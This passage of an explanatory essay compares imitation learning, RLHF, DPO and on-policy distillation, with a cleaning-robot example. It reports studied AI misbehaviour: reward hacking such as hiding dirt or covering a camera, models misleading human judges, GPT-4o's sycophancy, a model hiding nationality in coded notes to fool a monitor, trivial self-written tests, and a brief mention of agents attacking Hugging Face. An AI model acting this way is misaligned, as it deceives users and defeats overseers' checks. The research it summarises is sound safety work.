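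She would only have to be slightly more observant. The difference in effort is 0.2, which corresponds to a preference of 55%, so the robot would use the bin if she noticed the lump often enough to prefer the bin in 56% of comparisons. A poor judge can therefore be good enough if she leans slightly in the right direction, but even a careful judge isn't good enough if she can't see under the mat.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. They say bad behaviour can arise because the reward model doesn't match the judgements people would give, or because those judgements don't match what people want.

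### Over-optimizing a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the first gap. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of a person. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons made by the gold model. They then optimized language models against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

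The two optimization methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The true reward approximately followed

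- best-of-n: R = d · (g − h · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (g − h · ln d)

where g and h are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The first reflects how quickly optimization improves the responses at the start, and the second how much errors in the reward model take away later. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of g = 1 and h = 0.2, the formula gives:

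| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, picking from 60,000 responses gives a worse answer than picking from 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000, and the results agreed with it.

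Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in true reward on their own. Suppose each score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. Selecting more strictly keeps improving the responses, but at half the apparent rate. For the true reward to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the responses in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length after it has stopped helping.

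Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were little better than chance. The KL penalty made true reward stop rising sooner but did not increase it at a given KL distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Over-optimization also occurs in some newer methods that skip the reward model and train a language model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Correcting for response length during training didn't stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

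Gao and colleagues couldn't find an equally clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point and has M comparisons to learn from, they prove that

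gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of a group of random draws improves very slowly as the group grows. With σ and p equal to 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 38%.

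The result also suggests stopping when the policy's divergence reaches a limit that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would justify roughly doubling the limit. A policy that moves further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

In the theory, learning that one response is good gives no information about similar ones, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize. The rule still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. But a large reward model again supplied the judgements, so the experiments can't show what happens when people make systematic mistakes.

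### Asking again during training

The standard remedy for over-optimization is to keep collecting judgements while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected them all at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept repeating the same rally. The early clips hadn't included such rallies, so the reward model had never learned what was wrong with them. Leike and colleagues cite a later Atari study in which agents exploited reward models that the researchers had stopped updating.

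Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true reward should rise by h · d · ln k. At the distance where true reward would peak in a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much. This prediction assumes that g and h stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the rounds become short enough.

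New judgements help when a person can see what has gone wrong. The rater at the camera will see the robot lift the mat's edge only if the clip includes it. If she sees only the finished table, her choices will still be split evenly in the tenth round, as they were in the first.

### Convincing without being correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures the second gap, between what people approve and what they want, by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

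Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. The judges also accepted wrong answers more often:

| Experiment | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
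| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the reading model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading but passed the few tests the judges wrote. Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to resemble the way their judges worked. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

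Researchers often cite the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that its training was ordinary. In the code, they found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. The model in training received a passage cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can't check the answers, so training can improve little except how persuasive they sound.

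Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, on general chat preferences, with a newer model. They gave both networks the full passage and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model or its prompting, as well as on the missing text.

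Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that withholding the passage imitates the conditions of real raters, who have no time to check long documents. This is a reasonable description of some raters, but withholding the passage means the reading experiments test what happens when the judge can't check the answer, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

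The critique also doesn't refute all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they looked only briefly at the programming task. In that task, the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. They accept that RLHF creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has already caused problems in products trained on user feedback.

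### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

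OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.64 to 0.55. If they count for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60.

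OpenAI's usual tests before release missed the problem, and none of them checked for sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in that judgement. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well.

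Someone who clicks a button after one reply is also judging too early. A user may enjoy being encouraged to quit her job and regret quitting a few weeks later. In its first statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Chandna and colleagues stress that these users differ from the paid annotators in standard RLHF, who follow instructions and have less reason to enjoy flattery. The incident is therefore strong evidence about training on users' reactions but weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

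OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. This gives expert judgement more weight, but it only helps if the experts notice the problem.

### Helping the person who judges

Another approach is to help people judge better. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which people use one trained agent to help them evaluate the next. A user training an agent to write novels, for example, would need to read every draft. Assistants could instead summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each task is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback. Those assistants then help train more capable agents, which help evaluate harder work.

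An assistant that lifts the mat could help the rater at the table. Suppose it shows her the hidden dirt in one comparison out of eight, and she prefers the bin 95% of the time in those comparisons. In the rest she splits evenly, as before. Her overall preference for the bin is just under 56%, which is enough to outweigh the extra effort. The assistant doesn't have to look under the mat every time, as long as it reports honestly what it finds.

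Leike and colleagues raise two difficulties with their own proposal. First, if the assistants neglect some aspect of the task, such as whether the novel copies another book, the new agent may do anything in that respect. Second, nobody knows whether errors accumulate. An assistant with a small flaw could help to train a worse one, or the process might reduce such errors if agents also learn to look for each other's mistakes.

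They presented this in 2018 as a research direction, with no guarantee of success. By 2024, researchers had tried helping human judges in several ways, including breaking tasks into parts, written critiques and debates between models. Wen and colleagues point out that most of these studies didn't test the subtle, misleading errors that judges most need help with.

### Approving steps instead of outcomes

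Assistance may not be enough if an agent finds strategies that no judge can follow. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to stop the agent from learning such strategies. They define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn its reward. An example is covering the camera with a photograph of a clean table and then never working again.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, MONA counts only the immediate reward and adds the overseer's approval:

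r₀ + approval₀

To give approval, the overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without watching what happens next. The agent still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to help.

The taped photograph earns the robot 0.8 on the first day, less than the 0.9 for using the mat. It earns more only over several days, and MONA doesn't count the later ones. Now suppose the bin is full, and emptying it tonight would reduce the robot's reward by 0.1 and earn nothing until tomorrow. A robot that ignored the future would never do it. If the owner recognizes the benefit and gives 0.5 in approval, the robot gets 0.4 for emptying the bin, but she has no reason to approve of a photograph over the lens.

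Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. They also tested MONA in three small settings where ordinary reinforcement learning learns to cheat:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program could pass.
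- A language model reviewed loan applications while a monitor watched its notes for references to nationality. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in its notes in a coded form and use it in the decision.
- A simple agent moved blocks in a grid under a camera. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera so that it could score twice.

MONA avoided the cheating in each setting without anyone having to detect it. In the programming task, the MONA model earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary one but did much better on high-quality tests that it hadn't seen. Suppose, for illustration, that careful and trivial tests both earn 1 for being valid, but the program then passes 60% of the careful ones and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training gives the trivial tests a total of 2.0 and the careful ones 1.6. Under MONA, the choice of tests gets no credit for the program's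 later success, so even slight approval for careful tests is enough to make the model prefer them.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after an action. If the owner approved of actions after looking at next week's camera pictures, taping over the lens would again look like a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that multi-step cheating can return when approval depends on outcomes. This requirement rules out some convenient ways of generating feedback automatically. But the overseer doesn't need perfect foresight, because even noisy approval could work well in their tests.

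MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, so the robot may still sweep the dirt under the mat. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as another example, since one flattering reply can earn approval immediately. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. If a model has learned to cheat elsewhere, MONA may not remove the habit, even though it doesn't reward it.

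MONA probably reduces performance too, because an agent trained with it gives up good strategies that people can't understand along with the bad ones. For example, Go experts at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a blunder, and an overseer who had to approve it in advance would probably have rejected it. In January 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on existing systems because they thought the risks from strategies that people can't understand were still limited.

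## How different are imitation and reinforcement learning underneath?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual last stage of RLHF, is a form of imitation. Its exact solution is a policy that combines the reference policy with the reward, and the agent learns to copy that policy.

### The policy that a KL penalty leads to

For a single choice among several actions, the objective is

J(π) = E[ r(a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

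and the policy that maximizes it, which we can call π₁, is

π₁(a) = π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(b) · e^(r(b)/β) over all actions b, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zeng and colleagues use the same formula to describe a human writer who has habits as well as preferences. To see why it solves the agent's problem, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(a) = β · log( π₁(a) / π₀(a) ) + β · log Z

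If we put this expression in place of the reward in the objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π₁)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π₁ and negative otherwise. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to the target π₁.

For the table-clearing robot, take the demonstrator as the reference and use the rewards after effort, which are 0.7 for the bin (A), 0.9 for the mat (B) and 0 for doing nothing (C). The solution depends on β:

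| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the demonstrator) | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 0.2, the robot uses the bin more often than the demonstrator does, because it has almost stopped standing idle. At lower values of β, the mat's extra 0.2 of reward has more effect. The demonstrator is 89 times as likely to use the bin as the mat, and the reward multiplies the odds of the mat relative to the bin by e^(0.2/β), so the robot uses the mat more often than the bin once β falls below about 0.045. An action with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its reward.

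The training program described earlier multiplies each probability by e^(0.1 × reward) in every round, so after n rounds it has multiplied each one by e^(0.1n × reward). Stopping there gives exactly the policy that a KL penalty with β = 10/n would give from the same starting point. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

### What each direction of KL punishes

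As shown earlier from the clone's loss, cloning also minimizes a KL divergence, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. It minimizes KL(data ‖ π), while penalized reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ target). Papers call one "forward" and the other "reverse", but they don't all assign the names the same way.

The order matters because KL divergence is an average over the first distribution. KL(data ‖ π) averages over what the demonstrator did, so it is large when the policy almost never does something she does fairly often. Strange new behaviour increases it only indirectly, by taking probability away from her actions. KL(π ‖ target) averages over what the agent does, so it rises sharply if the agent takes actions that the target would almost never take, but only slightly if the agent leaves out some of the target's actions.

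Suppose a vase stands between the robot's arm and the dirt. The demonstrator reaches around it on the left 49.5% of the time and on the right 49.5% of the time, and knocks straight into it 1% of the time. The robot's network is so limited that it can learn only two policies. One reaches left, right and straight ahead equally often. The other reaches left 98% of the time, right 1% and straight ahead 1%.

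| Policy | KL from demonstrator to policy | KL from policy to demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| All three directions equally | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Nearly always left | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Cloning chooses the first policy, which hits the vase a third of the time. Minimizing the divergence in the other direction chooses the second, which rarely hits the vase but almost never goes to the right. Researchers call the first result mode covering and the second mode seeking. Zeng and colleagues note that mode seeking can be preferable if we want to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others. Mode seeking requires new behaviour from the learner during training, and an estimate of how likely the demonstrator would have been to do each thing the learner does. Another network can supply these probabilities, which people can't easily provide.

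If the network can match the target exactly, both directions lead to the same policy. The difference matters when the network is too limited to match the target or when training stops too early.

We can also write cloning as reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues show that the update in supervised fine-tuning equals a reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1/π(y | x) for the demonstrated response and 0 for every other response. The reward is 100 if the model gives the demonstrated response a probability of 0.01, but 2 if the probability is 0.5, so unlikely examples have the most influence on the update. To correct this and improve generalization, they propose multiplying each token's loss by the token's predicted probability.

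Averaged over many recordings, the implied reward for an action is the demonstrator's probability of taking it divided by the robot's. A robot that chooses each action equally often gets 2.67 for the bin, 0.03 for the mat and 0.30 for doing nothing. Once it matches the demonstrator, it gets 1 for every action, so the reward no longer favors one action over another. The camera reward for each action doesn't depend on how often the robot takes it, so without a penalty the robot keeps changing until it always uses the mat.

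### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

The solution of the penalized objective also gives a shortcut through RLHF. The rearranged formula expresses the reward in terms of the best policy, but it contains log Z, which nobody can compute for a language model because Z is a sum over every possible response. However, log Z cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in the Bradley–Terry model, preferences between the two depend only on this difference.

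*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, builds a training method on this fact. It puts the policy being trained, π, in place of the best policy and defines

d = β · log( π(y₁) / π₀(y₁) ) − β · log( π(y₂) / π₀(y₂) )

P(1 beats 2) = e^d / (e^d + 1)

Training then minimizes −log P for the responses that people chose. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, and it needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses from the policy.

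Leaving effort aside, suppose the rater at the camera again prefers the bin to doing nothing 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. The demonstrator's odds of using the bin rather than doing nothing are 8.9 to 1. With β = 1, DPO multiplies these by 19, giving 169 to 1. The rater prefers the bin to the mat half the time, so the odds between those two stay at 89 to 1. The trained robot uses the bin 98.3% of the time, uses the mat 1.1% of the time and does nothing 0.6% of the time. RLHF leads to the same policy if the bin and the mat each get a reward of 2.94 and doing nothing gets 0.

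Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO performs as well as or better than existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning. They did not determine how well it generalizes to new situations compared with using an explicit reward model.

Zeng and colleagues see a weakness in DPO. Its loss depends only on responses that appear in the comparisons, so probability can drift to others. They give an example with three responses, where the reference policy chooses each of the first two half the time and never the third. The only comparison favours the first over the second. DPO reaches its lowest loss as long as the second response has zero probability and the first has some, even if nearly all of the probability goes to the third. RLHF with the same reference policy always chooses the first. They also cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 judged a set of dialogues. A model trained with RLHF won 42% of the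 time, a model trained with DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

### When the two routes reach the same policy

It is odd that RLHF does better at all. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. Using it to score the policy's new responses adds no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalise this argument as a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, then try to explain why practice doesn't follow it.

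Each policy implies a reward for any response, namely the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the response's tokens. The theorem compares training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning with fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which means making the observed choices as probable as possible. The two procedures produce the same policy under these conditions:

- The reward models that training can choose from are exactly the rewards implied by the available policies.
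- Both procedures find the true optimum.
- Reinforcement learning has no reference policy and gets a bonus for randomness instead, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards choosing evenly.

A second version includes a reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO coincide, assuming also that the network can represent the best policy exactly. Both versions hold regardless of how many comparisons there are or how varied they are, because if each reward corresponds to exactly one policy and vice versa, choosing the reward that best fits the data is the same problem as choosing the policy that best fits the data.

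The three-response example doesn't contradict this, because the match between rewards and policies doesn't hold there. The reference gives the third response zero probability, so a policy that gave it any probability would correspond to an infinite reward.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about SPIN, a method that learns from demonstrations by treating each one as the winner of a comparison and the model's own response to the same prompt as the loser. With a linear loss, the model's own responses add nothing to the update on average, so the average update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning.

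### Why new responses still help

In practice, online training, which uses new responses, usually works better than offline training, which uses only the recorded comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested the difference on summarization, using the small open Pythia language models. For offline training, they applied DPO to recorded human comparisons. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, human comparisons, optimizer and settings.

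With GPT-4o as the judge, online training raised the win rate by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and this gap stayed roughly constant across different amounts of human data. A round of online training even improved a model that had already been trained offline on the same comparisons.

They considered several explanations. The first was that a model simply learns more from responses it is likely to write. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the new responses help when a reward model trained on the old ones supplies all the labels. They tested the others:

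| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training fails to stay close to the reference policy | Use the same penalty in both | The gap remained |
| Extra examples make the search for a good policy easier | Nearly triple the online data with more prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | Take all responses from a single model | Online training still improved on offline |
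| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | Compare them with the rewards that policies imply | They did, but they were also better on familiar ones |

The last result is informative, but it doesn't explain why the reward models judge better than the policies even on familiar responses, given that both started from the same network and learned from the same comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues answer that checking a solution is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a network can learn what counts as success by learning only that paths which reach the goal without going through a wall are better than all others, but to get through the maze it has to learn the best direction in every cell. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, they will learn the reward sooner than the policy. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that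 do well on some simple reward, whereas offline training searches all policies.

This also explains why DPO doesn't get the same benefit, although its policy implies a reward. The probability that a good policy gives to a token depends on everything that token makes possible later in the response. DPO therefore has to learn the long-term value of each token, which is as complicated as the policy. These values follow from the policy by taking a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a simple reward requires planning. The reward and the policy are interchangeable in the theorem, but the policy can be much harder to learn.

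Several results support this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging a summary is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if checking were no easier than writing, and tested this in two ways. In the first test, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, the reward counted how many words a summary shared, in order, with one that a person had written. Anyone who knows that summary well enough to check the score could write it out. Online training didn't improve the score, but more offline training still raised it slightly, so the model hadn't reached a ceiling.

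Correct predictions of this kind are better evidence than the failure of rival explanations. But a two-word summary also leaves little room for any method to improve, and all the experiments involved small models writing summaries. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation, and they don't rule out contributions from the others. They expect a larger advantage in tasks that require longer planning, but they didn't test this.

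Leike and colleagues rely on judging being easier than doing. If this explanation is right, that difference also lets a model learn more from the same human judgements. But a simple reward isn't necessarily the right one. "The table looks clean" may be easier to learn than "the dirt is in the bin", and a search limited to policies that do well on simple rewards would then sooner find a policy that hides the dirt under the mat.

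### Whose behaviour, and what kind of signal?

Comparisons between imitation and reinforcement learning usually change two things at once. One is whose behaviour the agent learns from, which may be somebody else's recordings or its own attempts. The other is the signal, which may be guidance on each action or a single judgement of the result. The methods described so far cover all four combinations:

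| Behaviour in training | Guidance on each step | Judgement of the whole result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in advance | Behavioural cloning, supervised fine-tuning | DPO on recorded comparisons |
| Produced by the learner | DAgger, on-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning, RLHF |

On-policy distillation is the clearest case of a method that is half imitation and half reinforcement learning. A student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In the version described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from an AI company, the student's reward for each token is

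log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is −3.9. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the reward is 0.18. Maximizing the average reward minimizes the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. This objective is the same as the penalized objective with the teacher as the reference and no other reward. Thinking Machines Lab notes that developers can add this reward to some reinforcement learning programs by changing one line of code.

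The company compares the three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, since you find out who won but not which moves decided the game. Fine-tuning on a teacher's responses is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of your own moves.

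In one example, a student model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but it didn't penalize the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from that reasoning. The teacher's probabilities therefore show where a response goes wrong, which a single reward for the answer can't do, but they can't replace checking the result.

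The detailed signal can greatly reduce the computing needed. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen3 developers' results for a student model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own experiment, the company used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimates that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts in total, assuming the earlier trend continued.

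These savings depend on already having a teacher that can do the task, so they don't show that distillation could have produced the teacher's ability. Even a strong teacher may not be enough. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), distillation succeeds only if the student and teacher have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher has capabilities the student hasn't already encountered in training, which even a teacher with higher scores can lack.

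Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that the teacher would probably have produced. That makes the reward unhackable by the teacher's standards, but not necessarily by the owner's. If the teacher is a robot that hides dirt under the mat, the student will earn full reward for hiding it too.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

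Many researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning teaches general skills and fine-tuning teaches models to repeat their examples. An influential source of this view is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained models to play an arithmetic card game and to navigate real streets, then tested them on variants with different rules or different images. Models trained with reinforcement learning applied what they had learned to the variants, while fine-tuned models appeared to have memorized the training rules. Rewarding only the outcome also made the models better at recognizing what was in the images.

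Chu and colleagues, however, started reinforcement learning from a model they had already fine-tuned, so their comparison doesn't test the two methods in isolation. They report that fine-tuning was still necessary to make the model's output follow a stable format.

The data may also account for much of the difference. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap in models that handle images and text. It also cites work in which fairly small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's responses reasoned better than models trained with reinforcement learning.

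Filtering plausibly helps fine-tuning because common forms of reinforcement learning already filter their data automatically. They compare several of the model's answers to the same question and reinforce the ones that score above average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none is above average, and the question has no effect on the model. Without filtering, fine-tuning learns from every example, including those that are trivial or far too hard.

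Developers also sometimes want a model to memorize. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on its internal documents, which no public model had been trained on. A model will almost never state a fact by chance if it wasn't trained on it, so there is nothing for a reward to reinforce, but fine-tuning can raise the probability of new text from near zero. Jiang and colleagues likewise suggest adding the fine-tuning loss to reinforcement learning when a model needs additional knowledge.

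### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already has, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They repeated the training with dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier skills. Those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp fall in earlier skills.

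The reinforcement learning in these experiments had no KL penalty, but its policies still stayed closer to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a theorem about rewards of either 1 or 0. Under some technical conditions, a standard reinforcement learning method that starts from a policy π₀ ends at the policy that minimizes KL(π ‖ π₀) among policies that always earn the reward.

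In the robot example, with the camera score and no effort cost, the bin and the mat both earn 1 and doing nothing earns 0. Reinforcement learning that starts from the demonstrator's behavior removes the idleness and keeps the odds between the bin and the mat at 89 to 1, which leaves the robot only 0.11 from where it began. A clone of somebody who always hides the dirt gets the same perfect score but ends up 4.61 away. How far fine-tuning moves the robot depends on the examples.

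To test whether this distance causes the forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network that could recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing, and trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. They accepted any even digit as an answer for an even one, so many different policies could do the task perfectly. The KL divergence between the original and new policies, measured on the digits alone, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. How far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71%.

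A network fine-tuned on the perfectly correct set of answers calculated to be closest to the original network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. These two results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of the behaviour the model learns, and that fine-tuning on the right examples can have the same advantage.

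Similarly, when Thinking Machines Lab mixed ordinary chat into training on its documents, chat written by the model itself preserved the model's conversational skills better than chat from a larger model in the same family.

Reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers, unlike fine-tuning, and this difference might matter. Shenfeld and colleagues tested its effect separately from that of using the model's own responses. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as the full method, whereas an offline method that used wrong answers from another source caused about as much as fine-tuning. They conclude that learning from the model's own responses is what limits forgetting. Their theorem doesn't fully match their results, because it concerns the divergence from the new policy to the old, while the divergence in the other direction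 predicted forgetting slightly better (96% against 93%). They also tested only moderately large models, and can't yet explain why a large change on one task disturbs others.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) complicate the conclusion in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*. They trained copies of a model on different tasks and merged them in pairs by combining their weights. With two of the four merging methods they tried, models trained with reinforcement learning lost 7.1% of their performance on average, while fine-tuned models lost 19%. When they simply averaged the weights, the gap was smaller, 17% against 22%, and on logic puzzles even the models trained with reinforcement learning lost at least 24%.

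Ren and colleagues agree that learning from the model's own responses helps, but they name two further causes. First, reinforcement learning makes smaller changes as the model improves, because once nearly every answer earns the reward, few stand out from the average. Second, it uses wrong answers as well as right ones, which they think keeps the changes better confined to the task. In mathematics, they measured the total change in the weights as 6.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 2.36 for fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. On this measure, switching to the model's own answers accounts for much of the difference, but reinforcement learning still changes the weights only a third as much as fine-tuning on those answers does.

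This disagreement may come partly from what each group measured. Merging combines the weights directly, so their size and direction matter a great deal. Shenfeld and colleagues looked at forgetting in a single model and found that changes in the weights predicted it poorly.

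## How are the three combined in practice?

Most working systems combine at least two of the three methods, because one method can make up for another's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning can't improve a robot that never earns a reward, and asking people to compare clips of its behavior provides little information when every clip shows a failure. A few demonstrations can help the robot start succeeding, but a robot trained only to imitate tends to inherit its demonstrator's limits.

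Suppose that clearing the table takes ten arm movements, each in one of three directions, and that only one sequence gets the dirt into the bin. A robot that moves at random succeeds about once in 59,000 (3¹⁰) attempts. A robot trained by imitation that gets each movement right 90% of the time succeeds in about 35% of attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to reinforce and a human rater attempts worth comparing.

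### Nine Atari games without a score

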